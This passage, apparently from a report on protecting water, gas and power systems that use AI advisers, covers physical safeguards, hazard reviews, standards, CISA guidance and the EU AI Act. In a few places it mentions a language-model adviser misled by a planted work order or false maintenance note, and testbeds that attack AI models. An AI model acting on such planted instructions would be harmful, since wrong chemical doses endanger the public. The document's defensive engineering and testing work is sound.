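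The Saudi controllers had a physical key switch that could prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Staff at a plant that relies on a switch like this have to check its position regularly, preferably with a warning light that doesn't depend on the controller.

### How much each layer contributes

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which safeguards run on computers. Suppose a plant has a fault once every ten years, on average, that would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. Engineers call this a demand rate of 0.1 a year. The plant has three layers of protection to prevent the fault from causing an explosion.

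| Layer | Does it depend on a computer? | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator response | Yes | 0.1 |
| Safety instrumented system | Yes | 0.01 |
| Relief valve | No | 0.01 |

An accident happens only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the expected rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

This is one accident in a million years. But an attacker who controls both digital layers can make them fail together, which is another common-cause failure. Suppose such an attack succeeds 0.1 times a year and also creates the dangerous pressure. The relief valve is then the only protection left, and it fails 1 time in 100, so the accident rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in a thousand years.

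| Cause | Accidents a year with the valve | Accidents a year without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Attacks that defeat both digital layers | 0.001 | 0.1 |

When attacks are included, the plant would have one accident every ten years without the valve and one every 1,000 years with it. Counting only ordinary faults, it would have one accident every 10,000 years without the valve, so the valve would seem unnecessary. Making the safety instrumented system ten times more reliable against ordinary faults would not change either figure that includes attacks.

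The attack rate is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody has enough data to estimate it for a particular plant. But the valve prevents 99% of these accidents whether attacks succeed once a decade or once a century, as long as an attacker can't make the valve more likely to fail. Better cybersecurity lowers the attack rate, so its effect multiplies with the valve's. If the plant also cut successful attacks to 0.01 a year, the accident rate with the valve would fall to 0.0001 a year.

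### Damage from ordinary commands

The US Department of Homeland Security's Aurora test in 2007 showed that commands alone can wreck heavy equipment. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory remotely opened and closed the breakers connecting a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to the grid. Each time the generator reconnected, it was out of step with the grid and jolted violently. It was soon shaking, smoking and badly damaged.

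Opening and closing a breaker are normal commands, so a check of each command's format would have accepted them, even though their timing caused the damage. A separate relay can keep a breaker open until the generator and the grid are in step. The relay is a physical safeguard in the strict sense only if nobody can change its settings over a network.

Stuxnet exploited equipment whose safety limits also relied on digital controls. Analysts found that the malware drove some of Iran's centrifuges far above their normal speed and then slowed them almost to a standstill. By one widely cited estimate, it destroyed about 1,000 of them. An earlier version interfered with valves meant to protect the centrifuges from high pressure, which were run by a programmable logic controller (PLC).

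A motor drive physically unable to exceed a safe speed would have prevented the overspeeding but not the slowdown. Slowing down can also damage a centrifuge, because it passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly. A physical safeguard protects against a particular kind of harm, so engineers have to work out in advance what could go wrong.

### Reviewing hazards for hackable scenarios

Chemical plants and refineries already use hazard and operability studies to identify what could go wrong. A team divides the plant into sections, asks what would happen in each if, for example, the pressure were too high or the flow reversed, and records the causes, consequences and safeguards. *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018) points out that these studies generally consider only unintentional causes, such as human error and equipment failure. An attacker,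 however, could cause a fault and disable the safeguards against it at the same time.

Marszal and McGlone's security review adds this possibility to the existing study. An article from the International Society of Automation, ISA (2016), had already described the method three years before their book. The review works through one scenario at a time:

1. Take a scenario from the hazard study, such as too much pressure in a tank.
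2. Ask whether a computer command could cause it. An attacker can close a motorized valve but not one that staff turn by hand. If no command could cause the scenario, go to the next one.
3. Ask whether an attacker could disable every safeguard. If at least one safeguard is out of reach, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, go to the next scenario.
4. If both the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, look at the consequence. Leave minor ones to ordinary cybersecurity.
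5. For a serious consequence, add a safeguard that nobody can hack, or set a security level, which specifies how strong the cyber protection of that part of the plant must be.

An operator's response to an alarm counts as a hackable safeguard, because an attacker who controls the system can silence the alarm and freeze the last normal reading on the screen. The same reasoning applies to a person's approval of an AI's advice if that person relies only on the screen.

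If the waterworks had the large pump, reviewers would flag the risk of a chlorine overdose, because an attacker could change the dose through the PLC, and the analyser, the alarm and the action gate all depend on computers. The smaller pump would prevent an overdose, provided that the interlock covered periods of low flow. Reviewers would also consider a dose of zero, which neither pump would prevent.

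Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, applies the method to an oil pipeline. An attacker disables the high-pressure shutdown and the alarms, then closes a valve downstream of a running pump. The pressure could rise until the pipe bursts. He lists four possible remedies:

| Remedy | How it protects the pipe |
|---|---|
| Stronger pipe | It can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce |
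| Relief valve | It sends excess oil back to the pump's inlet or to another safe place |
| Motor overload relay | It cuts the pump's power when the motor draws an abnormal current |
| Analog copy of the shutdown | A separate sensor and relay stop the process without a computer |

The analog copy is useful when no mechanical device can prevent the accident. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a chemical reactor in which a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which raises the temperature further. A relief valve can't stop this, and a stronger vessel doesn't help because the temperature has no upper limit. The solution is a second temperature sensor that outputs a current proportional to the temperature. When the current passes a set value, a simple relay cuts the power to a valve, which closes. An attacker who has taken over the digital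 safety system can't interfere with this circuit.

In the fifth step, the choice for the same reactor depends on the worst possible outcome. In Marszal's example, a fire that could kill one person requires the second of four security levels, which the plant can reach with familiar measures. A toxic cloud that could kill several people outside the plant requires the fourth level. Most plants couldn't reach that level without difficult and expensive changes, so the analog circuit becomes the better option.

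The review costs little for a plant that already has a hazard study. The consultant Dale Peterson (2019) called the book a "short and effective description" of the process. ISA reports that a 2017 technical report on safety systems includes a similar test. Marszal and McGlone claim that in a plant designed this way, an attacker with ample training and full access at the control desk might shut down the process but could do no physical damage.

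Both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that advises plants on these risks, so they have a commercial interest in the method. As evidence, they point out that cyberattacks have caused little physical damage to process plants, which they attribute to mechanical safeguards. That explanation is plausible, but it may also be that few attackers have had both the skill and the wish to cause an explosion.

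The claim also seems too strong in light of the layers calculation. Reviewers drop a scenario as soon as they find one safeguard that nobody can hack, but a relief valve that fails once in 100 times still leaves some risk. The review also misses any scenario left out of the hazard study it starts from. A team thinking about random failures might not have considered a breaker that opens and closes repeatedly at the worst moments, as in the Aurora test.

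### Cyber-Informed Engineering

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a broader approach for people who design infrastructure. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes how engineers can design equipment to limit the damage a cyberattack could do, at every stage from first concept to retirement. The approach complements cybersecurity standards and doesn't require engineers to become security experts.

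*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright, Lampe and Rawson, 2025) summarizes the approach in 12 principles, each with a question. The first question is which functions the system must keep and which consequences it must prevent. Another is how to turn "what ifs" into "even ifs". At the waterworks, engineers might start with "What if the adviser recommends ten times the right dose?" and change the design until the water will be safe even if it does.

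In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025) apply the principles to control loops. They look at what the loop measures, how far the actuator can push it and how much the surrounding structure can take. For example, a pipe is in danger if the pump can raise the pressure above what its wall can withstand. Engineers can use a weaker pump or a stronger pipe without knowing how an attacker might get in.

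Lampe and Gold sort engineered controls into three types. The examples in the last column are from the invented waterworks.

| Type | What it does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | Puts a physical mechanism in place of a digital one | Staff set the pump's speed with switches on its casing, not through software |
| Redundancy | Adds a physical mechanism to the digital one | The dosing pump runs only if both the PLC and a mechanical flow switch allow it |
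| Boundary | Backs up a digital limit with a physical one | The pump can't deliver more than 320 litres a day |

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on the laboratory's database of engineered controls, includes measures that work through algorithms as well as physical safeguards. For example, a PLC program that rejects implausible readings is useful, but Lampe and Gold acknowledge that an attacker who rewrites the controller's logic, perhaps through a supplier, could still defeat it.

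For the most critical organizations, the laboratory offers a more intensive version called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, the work has four phases:

1. Choose the events that would do the most damage, such as a poisoned water supply.
2. Map the equipment, people and processes that the critical function depends on.
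3. Work out what information, access and actions an attacker would need to cause each event.
4. Change the engineering or operations to prevent the event, and add "tripwires" that reveal an attacker's activity.

The third phase differs most from Marszal and McGlone's review because the laboratory's team traces a whole attack, while Marszal and McGlone ask only whether a cause or safeguard is hackable. Tracing the attack can reveal combinations of actions that a hazard study missed, and it shows which information the organization should guard. For a plant with an AI adviser, the map in the second phase would include the vendor, the data archive and the people who approve the advice.

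A full project takes nine to 12 months and needs a team of six to 12 staff, whose combined time amounts to one or two full-time jobs. The team also meets on site four to six times, for two or three days each time. A small waterworks is unlikely to manage that, but it could work out in an afternoon what its largest pump would do at full speed and how long its chemical tank would last.

### Merrimack Valley

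The gas accident in Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, shows that a safeguard can be immune to hacking and still fail. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied homes through old cast-iron mains. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Each station had two regulators, one after the other, so that the second could take over if the first failed. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line.

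On 13 September 2018, a crew replaced one of the mains with a plastic one. The sensing lines of both regulators at one station were still connected to the old main, according to *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents. When the crew isolated that main shortly before 4 p.m., its pressure fell. Both regulators responded as if the whole network were losing pressure and opened fully, releasing high-pressure gas into the low-pressure network.

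Flames from household appliances set homes on fire, and several homes exploded. The accident killed an 18-year-old man, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The company's control centre in Ohio could monitor the network but not control it. It received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. and phoned a technician two minutes later. By 4:16, the technician was reporting smoke and explosions. Another technician reached the station at about 4:30 and then shut off its regulators.

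The second regulator added no protection against this error because both relied on the same disconnected main. The station still met the federal requirements for protection against excess pressure. Some employees knew that the sensing lines had to be moved, and a 2016 email mentioned it, but investigators found no work order or formal plan for moving them.

NTSB had investigated a very similar accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a crew isolated a section of main that contained the regulators' sensing lines. After reviewing 50 years of such accidents, NTSB (2019) concluded that regulators and sensing lines alone are "not optimal" protection for low-pressure networks. It also found that a formal risk assessment would have identified the mistake.

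Relief valves could have reduced the danger, as could temporary slam-shut valves, which close when the pressure gets too high, or staff posted at critical points to close valves by hand. The automatic valves would have needed to measure the pressure in the new main, since a slam-shut valve connected to the old one would have received the same false signal. After the accident, the company installed high-pressure mains with a separate regulator at each home, so a fault in the main is now much less likely to affect a whole neighbourhood.

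Marszal and McGlone's review would probably have left out this scenario, because a construction crew caused it without any computer command. An AI adviser that plans maintenance could make the same error if the company's records didn't show where the sensing lines were. A utility therefore needs both an ordinary hazard study and a security review, and its physical safeguards need independent measurements as much as its software does.

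### Where physical safeguards fall short

A utility can copy a software check to 50 sites, but engineers have to size, install and test a relief valve for each one. Lampe and Gold describe this poor scalability as the main challenge for engineered controls, since engineers often design them for one specific situation. These controls are cheapest to add before construction. Buying a smaller dosing pump for a new waterworks may cost nothing extra, while strengthening an existing pipeline could mean digging up many kilometres of pipe.

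A physical limit, like a fixed limit in software, may block useful settings. If the town grows and the waterworks has to treat 20,000 cubic metres a day, the small pump can provide only 2 milligrams per litre, less than the usual dose of 2.5. The works could keep a second pump behind a locked, hand-operated valve, but someone would have to be there to open it in an emergency. Lampe and Gold give the example of replacing a software-configured motor drive with a simple starter. This removes a way for an attacker to change the settings, but the pump may use more energy.

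Many safeguards also protect equipment by stopping it. A shutdown is usually acceptable at a chemical plant, but an attacker who wants to cut off a town's water or electricity may trigger one. Storage can reduce the harm, as Braham's water tower did during the July 2026 attacks.

Relief valves become less reliable with age as springs weaken, moving parts stick and deposits block the outlets. If neglect raises a valve's chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.1, the accident rate under attack in the earlier calculation rises from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. The equipment that the valves protect also ages, and a corroded pipe may burst before the pressure is high enough to open its relief valve. Operators therefore have to test the valves regularly and lower the pressure limits as the pipe weakens.

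Most physical safeguards act when a measurement passes a threshold, so they can miss damage that builds up below it. An attacker or a faulty AI adviser could slowly crack a pipeline by raising and lowering its pressure many times a day within the permitted range. Water that is slightly too corrosive can dissolve lead from household pipes for months without triggering a safeguard.

Too little chlorine can be more dangerous than too much. In Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000, bacteria entered the town's water supply and the chlorine dose was too low to kill them. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. A small pump does not prevent underdosing. The waterworks could install a device that stops the supply when chlorine falls too low, but the town would then lose water for drinking and firefighting. Regular tests by hand protect better against slow changes.

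**Grid cascades.** No single device can keep a large power grid running, and a protective relay that disconnects one line to protect it may overload others. In the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected a major line at 16:05 even though there was no short circuit. The current was so high and the voltage so low that the readings matched the relay's settings for a short circuit. Disconnecting the line protected the equipment but helped the blackout spread.

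Operators can keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line, but an attacker may disconnect several at once. As a last resort, relays at substations across the network cut power to some customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. Each relay measures the frequency locally and acts on its own, so the scheme can work even if the control centre is out of action. However, many of the relays are digital, and an attacker might be able to reprogram them.

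## Official guidance and engineering standards

Governments and standards bodies have described many of the safeguards above in two separate sets of documents. The guidance on AI in OT is recent and mostly general. The engineering standards for control equipment are much more detailed, but most of them predate the use of AI advisers in control rooms. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

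### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published the guidance that deals most directly with AI advisers. It covers machine-learning models, large language models and AI agents, and groups its recommendations under four principles. The last column applies them to the invented waterworks.

| Principle | Main recommendations | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
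| Understand AI | Learn how AI fails, check that its developers built it securely, and train staff | Operators learn what the adviser bases its dose on and how to check the water without it |
| Consider AI use in OT | Ask whether established technology would do, protect the plant's data and question suppliers | The manager compares the adviser with a simple dosing formula in the PLC |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities and test the AI away from the live plant first | The works and the vendor agree who may update the model |
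| Embed oversight and failsafes | Log what the AI does, involve people in critical decisions and keep a way to run without it | The works records every proposed dose and can return to a fixed one |

The second principle includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The buyer sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A waterworks could do the same, for example by requiring an AI adviser to keep chlorine closer to 2 milligrams per litre than its operators do now.

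CISA also advises utilities to ask suppliers which software components a product contains, where its AI model runs and whether it can work without a constant internet connection. It says the contract should let the utility turn AI features off and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. If a faulty update reached one waterworks first, such a report could protect the vendor's other customers.

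The guidance's firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA's reason is that AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions.

The guidance is less clear about what counts as a safety decision. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety and cites chemical delivery systems as an example of equipment that can hurt people. On that reading, choosing a chlorine dose is a safety decision, and a language model shouldn't make it. But if the model only proposes a dose and an operator chooses it, the operator has arguably made the decision. The guidance doesn't address this case, which is the usual one for an AI adviser. Its list of possible uses of AI includes small predictive models that help a controller maintain a known safe state, so it doesn't appear to exclude all machine learning from safety.

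CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them, but it doesn't prohibit direct control. If an AI system does change control logic, CISA advises the utility to add points at which a person steps in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley of Noma Security interprets the guidance as making AI an adviser rather than a controller. That fairly describes CISA's preference, but a utility that gave an AI direct control within limits could still be following the guidance.

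CISA also recommends the push design and the conventional or manual fallback described earlier, and advises utilities to set thresholds in advance for switching to the fallback. For example, the waterworks might return to a fixed dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre whenever two hand-held tests in a row differed from the adviser's prediction by more than 0.3 (an invented threshold). Staff would also have to cover AI failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass the AI.

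The website The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. For an AI system that only sets a dose, conventional automation is therefore a more realistic fallback than manual operation.

Practice also lags behind the advice on active control. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), a SANS survey found that 37% of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimization or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could do so. AI products typically involve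 an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and SANS found that none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

The agencies "encourage" operators to follow the guidance but set no penalty for ignoring it. They also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for infrastructure, and that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions. Operators have to consult the older engineering standards for exact requirements.

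### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main international standard for the security of industrial control systems. A plant that follows it divides its equipment into zones, which are groups of devices with the same security needs, and identifies the connections between them, called conduits. Engineers assess the risk to each zone and conduit, then choose one of four target security levels for each, based on the kind of attacker that zone or conduit must withstand.

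| Security level | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The waterworks might have four zones: the PLC and operator screens, a separate safety cut-out that stops the dosing pump, a server that holds copies of readings for the AI adviser, and the office. IEC 62443 requires the plant to keep business systems out of the control zones and to separate safety equipment from everything else where it can. If it can't, the whole zone containing the safety equipment counts as safety-related.

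The standard treats an AI server like any other computer. If the adviser only displays a dose, a single one-way conduit carries readings to it. If the adviser controlled the dose directly, the works would need a second conduit for commands. Anyone who took over the adviser could use that conduit to reach the PLC, so the works might have to raise the adviser's zone to the PLC's security level. This could be expensive if the adviser runs in a vendor's cloud.

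IEC 62443 is much less useful against bad advice. Its security levels rank attackers by skill and resources, and a model that has drifted isn't an attacker. A correctly identified AI adviser could recommend a harmful chemical dose through an approved conduit without breaking any rule. So could a language model misled by a planted work order, if the order arrived through the normal maintenance system.

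On 29 April 2026, five US bodies published a related guide, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Under zero trust, being inside the network isn't enough for a device or user to be trusted. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026), a summary from the US water sector's information-sharing body, describes checking access continuously, based on identity, context and risk. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the guide keeps zones and conduits in the approach.

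Zero trust addresses the weakness in the Polish private network, where any connected device could contact any other. At the waterworks, the vendor's technician would have to prove their identity for each task and could reach only the adviser's server. Zero trust wouldn't help with a false chlorine reading from an analyser that had passed every identity check.

### Reliability and independence of safety functions

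Two other IEC standards deal with accidents of any cause. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. A waterworks can use IEC 61511 for its chemical dosing, although many small works lack the safety instrumented systems it covers.

Under both standards, engineers first decide how often they can tolerate a given accident, then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) high enough to meet that target. For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels are as follows.

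| Level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

An AI adviser that only recommends doses isn't a safety function, so it needs no safety integrity level (SIL). If it controls dosing directly, it is part of the ordinary control system, and IEC 61511 limits how much engineers may rely on that system. They may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. They may credit a protective function in an ordinary controller with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, and only if the function is independent of whatever caused the problem.

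Suppose the waterworks has the large dosing pump and will tolerate one dangerous overdose in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year (an invented target). The AI sets the dose directly. An action gate on a separate controller checks each dose, and the safety cut-out is the last protection. If the gate uses its own chlorine analyser, it can count for the full factor of ten:

0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 dangerous doses a year reach the cut-out

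0.0001 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 0.011

The cut-out may fail about once in 90 times, which is SIL 1. If the gate shares the AI's analyser, a false reading could defeat both, so engineers shouldn't count the gate for that cause:

0.0001 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.0011

Because one instrument is shared, the cut-out must be ten times as reliable. It may now fail only about once in every 900 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. It also needs its own analyser, or the same false reading could disable it too.

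The figure of 0.09 is the lowest the standard allows, and an AI system could do much worse. The adviser in the earlier example made about 105 wrong recommendations a year. If even two of them were dangerous, the cut-out would have to act more than once a year. The standards would then limit the cut-out's dangerous failures per hour rather than its failures per use.

When a person enters the dose, a hazard study would normally list an overdose under operator error. Published rates for such errors generally describe people working without an AI adviser. The study team would have to judge whether the adviser makes a wrong entry more or less likely, because the standards contain no figure for that.

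### AI inside a safety function

A vendor might also offer to replace the cut-out's fixed limit with a learned model that detects danger earlier. IEC 61508 makes this difficult. Its 2010 edition lists software techniques by SIL and rates the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer who uses a technique with that rating must justify it. The entry suggests caution but is not a general ban, since it predates modern language models and covers only one use of AI.

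Test results alone are unlikely to provide the justification. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 uses, the minimum requirement for SIL 2, a developer would need to test it on about 300 independent, realistic emergencies with no failures. SIL 3 would require about 3,000. The waterworks has too few floods on record to supply that many, and the model would need testing again each time it was retrained. The standards also require evidence that the developer avoided design errors, which is hard to provide when nobody wrote the model's rules.

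ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies AI by its role in relation to safety functions. The AI may make decisions within a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one only indirectly, or have no effect on one because the plant keeps the two separate. The report also classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it. Some models are simple enough for the usual methods, some need additional methods, and for others no adequate methods are known.

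The dosing adviser would probably affect safety indirectly, because its mistakes could make the cut-out act more often. A cut-out that used machine learning would be in the most demanding category. One approach in the report is to use a conventional function to keep the AI within safe limits, much as the Simplex architecture does. As a technical report, it contains only advice, and ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

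### Security standards for AI and NIST's drafts

For the security of the AI software itself, CISA refers operators to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI): baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, a guide to applying them, and a report on the security of the data supply chain. ETSI has since turned the baseline requirements into a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements cover an AI system from design to disposal and are mainly useful to operators in contracts, since the vendor does most of the work of meeting them. They are written for AI in general and don't specify what should happen when a wrong output could change how a pump runs.

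NIST is revising SP 800-82, its main guide to operational technology (OT) security, whose current edition dates from 2023. In January 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the agency planned to add guidance on AI and machine learning. NIST's September announcement of the full draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists more material on water systems, cloud services, network monitoring and zero trust, but doesn't mention AI. The list is only a summary, so the draft may still cover AI. NIST accepted comments until 30 November.

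*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a more relevant document, a profile that will apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators state what they need from an AI product in terms that developers can act on. The note's examples include diagnostic assistants whose recommendations an auditor can trace, and optimization software that gradually reduces its role under bad conditions and alerts its supervisors. The note sets no requirements, and no draft of the profile seems to have followed yet. The framework is also under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

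NIST has also drafted a profile on cybersecurity and AI for organizations of all kinds. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting against attacks that use AI, and it gives each item a priority from 1 to 3. A small utility might find this ranking more useful than another list of principles.

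Guidance on incident response is also unfinished. CISA recommends that operators add AI to their incident plans, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST still has to update its general guide to cover AI. NIST is considering one part on attacks and possibly another on malfunctions and unintended actions. The waterworks would need both parts, because a wrong dose could result from an attack, a malfunction or an unintended action, and staff would have to respond before they knew the cause.

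### The Department of Energy's testbeds

A utility can learn more about a particular AI system by testing it than by reading a standard. In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a platform for testing AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and run attacks against it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and buyers can use them to compare products.

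Stormbreaker, released in July, extends the platform to language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two testing methods. Testers can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the simulated plant, and measure the effect. They can also make a task harder until the model fails.

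If Stormbreaker could simulate the waterworks, testers might give a language-model adviser the same flood twice, once with a false maintenance note and once without. They could then gradually increase the analyser's error to find the point at which the adviser proposed a dangerous dose. Both tests are hypothetical; the department's own examples concern power systems and whether AI can help defend or attack them. Its announcement includes no results. Utilities and technology companies can ask to take part, but a good result wouldn't certify a product.

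Sandia National Laboratories is building another test environment, STAISYS, which puts AI into emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them. Executive Gov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* lists it as part of the same federal research programme.

### What remains for the waterworks to decide

The documents give the waterworks much of the guidance it needs on how to arrange its equipment, but little on how well the AI adviser must perform.

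| Question | What the documents provide | What the works must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the adviser run? | Outside the control zone, with readings pushed out to it | Whether a firewall is enough or it needs a data diode |
| May a language model choose the dose? | Almost certainly not, if this is a safety decision | Whether a proposal that an operator approves counts as one |
| May a predictive model set the dose directly? | Yes, with limits and ways for a person to intervene | The permitted range and speed of change |
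| May the cut-out share equipment with the adviser? | Not if one failure could disable both | Which less obvious links remain, such as one technician who calibrates every analyser |
| How reliable must the cut-out be? | A method for calculating it | How often an overdose is tolerable |
| When should the adviser be switched off? | When it passes a threshold set in advance | The threshold, and who acts on it at night |
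| How often must the adviser be right? | No figure | The target, and how long to test before relying on it |

Some of these answers depend on one another. If the AI can change the dose only within a narrow range, a wrong dose does less harm, so the cut-out does not need to be as reliable. The works would do best to complete its hazard study before deciding how much authority to give the AI. Accepting a vendor's default settings would set that authority before the study was done.

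### Too general, or too expensive?

Operators could object that CISA's guidance does not specify how much caution is enough. It advises them to "use caution" with active systems and to seek explanations "where possible", but sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum size for an automatic change. Its worked example, which concerns a generator, lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early and omits far more serious hazards, such as a chemical overdose.

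No single numerical limit would suit every plant. Capping each change at 10% makes sense for a chlorine dose but not for a circuit breaker. Nine agencies in seven countries also had to agree on the guidance. These are good reasons for leaving out numbers, but they don't explain the lack of worked examples for particular sectors. NIST's infrastructure profile could provide such examples, and Sheh and Stanley have asked operators to send in use cases and point out gaps in existing advice.

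According to Help Net Security, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends four checks between the AI and the controller: rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging anything outside the normal range and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. An engineer at a waterworks could build the first three into the programmable logic controller (PLC).

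Cost is a more serious problem for small utilities. To follow the joint guidance in full, a utility needs OT, IT and AI specialists, regular audits, a test system, simulated attacks and continual monitoring. A waterworks with a handful of staff has few of these, and the guidance doesn't estimate what they would cost. IEC and ISO also charge for their standards, and applying them usually requires a specialist. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* after discussions with nearly 70 participants. According to The IT Nerd, they include better funding for operators with few resources. The industry would benefit from such spending, but these operators do have a shortage.

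A small utility can arguably avoid most of the cost of safeguards by not using AI. According to NSA (2025), the joint guidance advises operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. A waterworks with a steady groundwater source may gain little from an AI adviser, since the right chemical dose hardly changes. If it does want one, it can leave out the connection back to the equipment, which is the expensive part. An operator who reads the proposed dose on a separate screen and tests the water by hand doesn't need a command conduit or approval software.

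This reply is weaker when the AI comes built into the equipment, because a town that buys one PLC every ten years has little power to set contract terms. Small utilities could gain bargaining power by buying together or using standard contract terms. Those terms could start by requiring the vendor to state in writing whether the product can send commands and to provide a way to switch off its AI features.

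## Laws and binding rules

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but operators can be fined for breaking a law. Few of the laws that cover pipelines, grids and waterworks mention AI. Most regulate either results, such as water quality, or computer security, so they apply whether a person or an AI model made the decision. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates some AI systems in infrastructure but probably excludes many that only give advice.

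### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. The list of these systems in Annex III of the Act includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but doesn't mention oil pipelines. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

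These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have to bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installed an AI adviser in November 2027 might never have to meet the duties for it, while a town that did the same would have less than three years to comply.

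### Whether an adviser is a safety component

The amending law also changed the definition of a safety component. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system can qualify if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, automation or user assistance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

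This text supports two opposite conclusions about the adviser at the invented waterworks. Chlorine protects people from infection, so an adviser that proposes the chlorine dose helps prevent a health risk, and a bad enough dose could make people ill. But the vendor could say that the adviser only optimizes the dose, that an operator makes the decision, and that a separate cut-out would stop an overdose.

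The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to settle such cases. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The AI is intended as a safety component.
- It is used in managing and operating one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- The organization using it is a "critical entity", which means that a national government has designated it under a separate EU directive.

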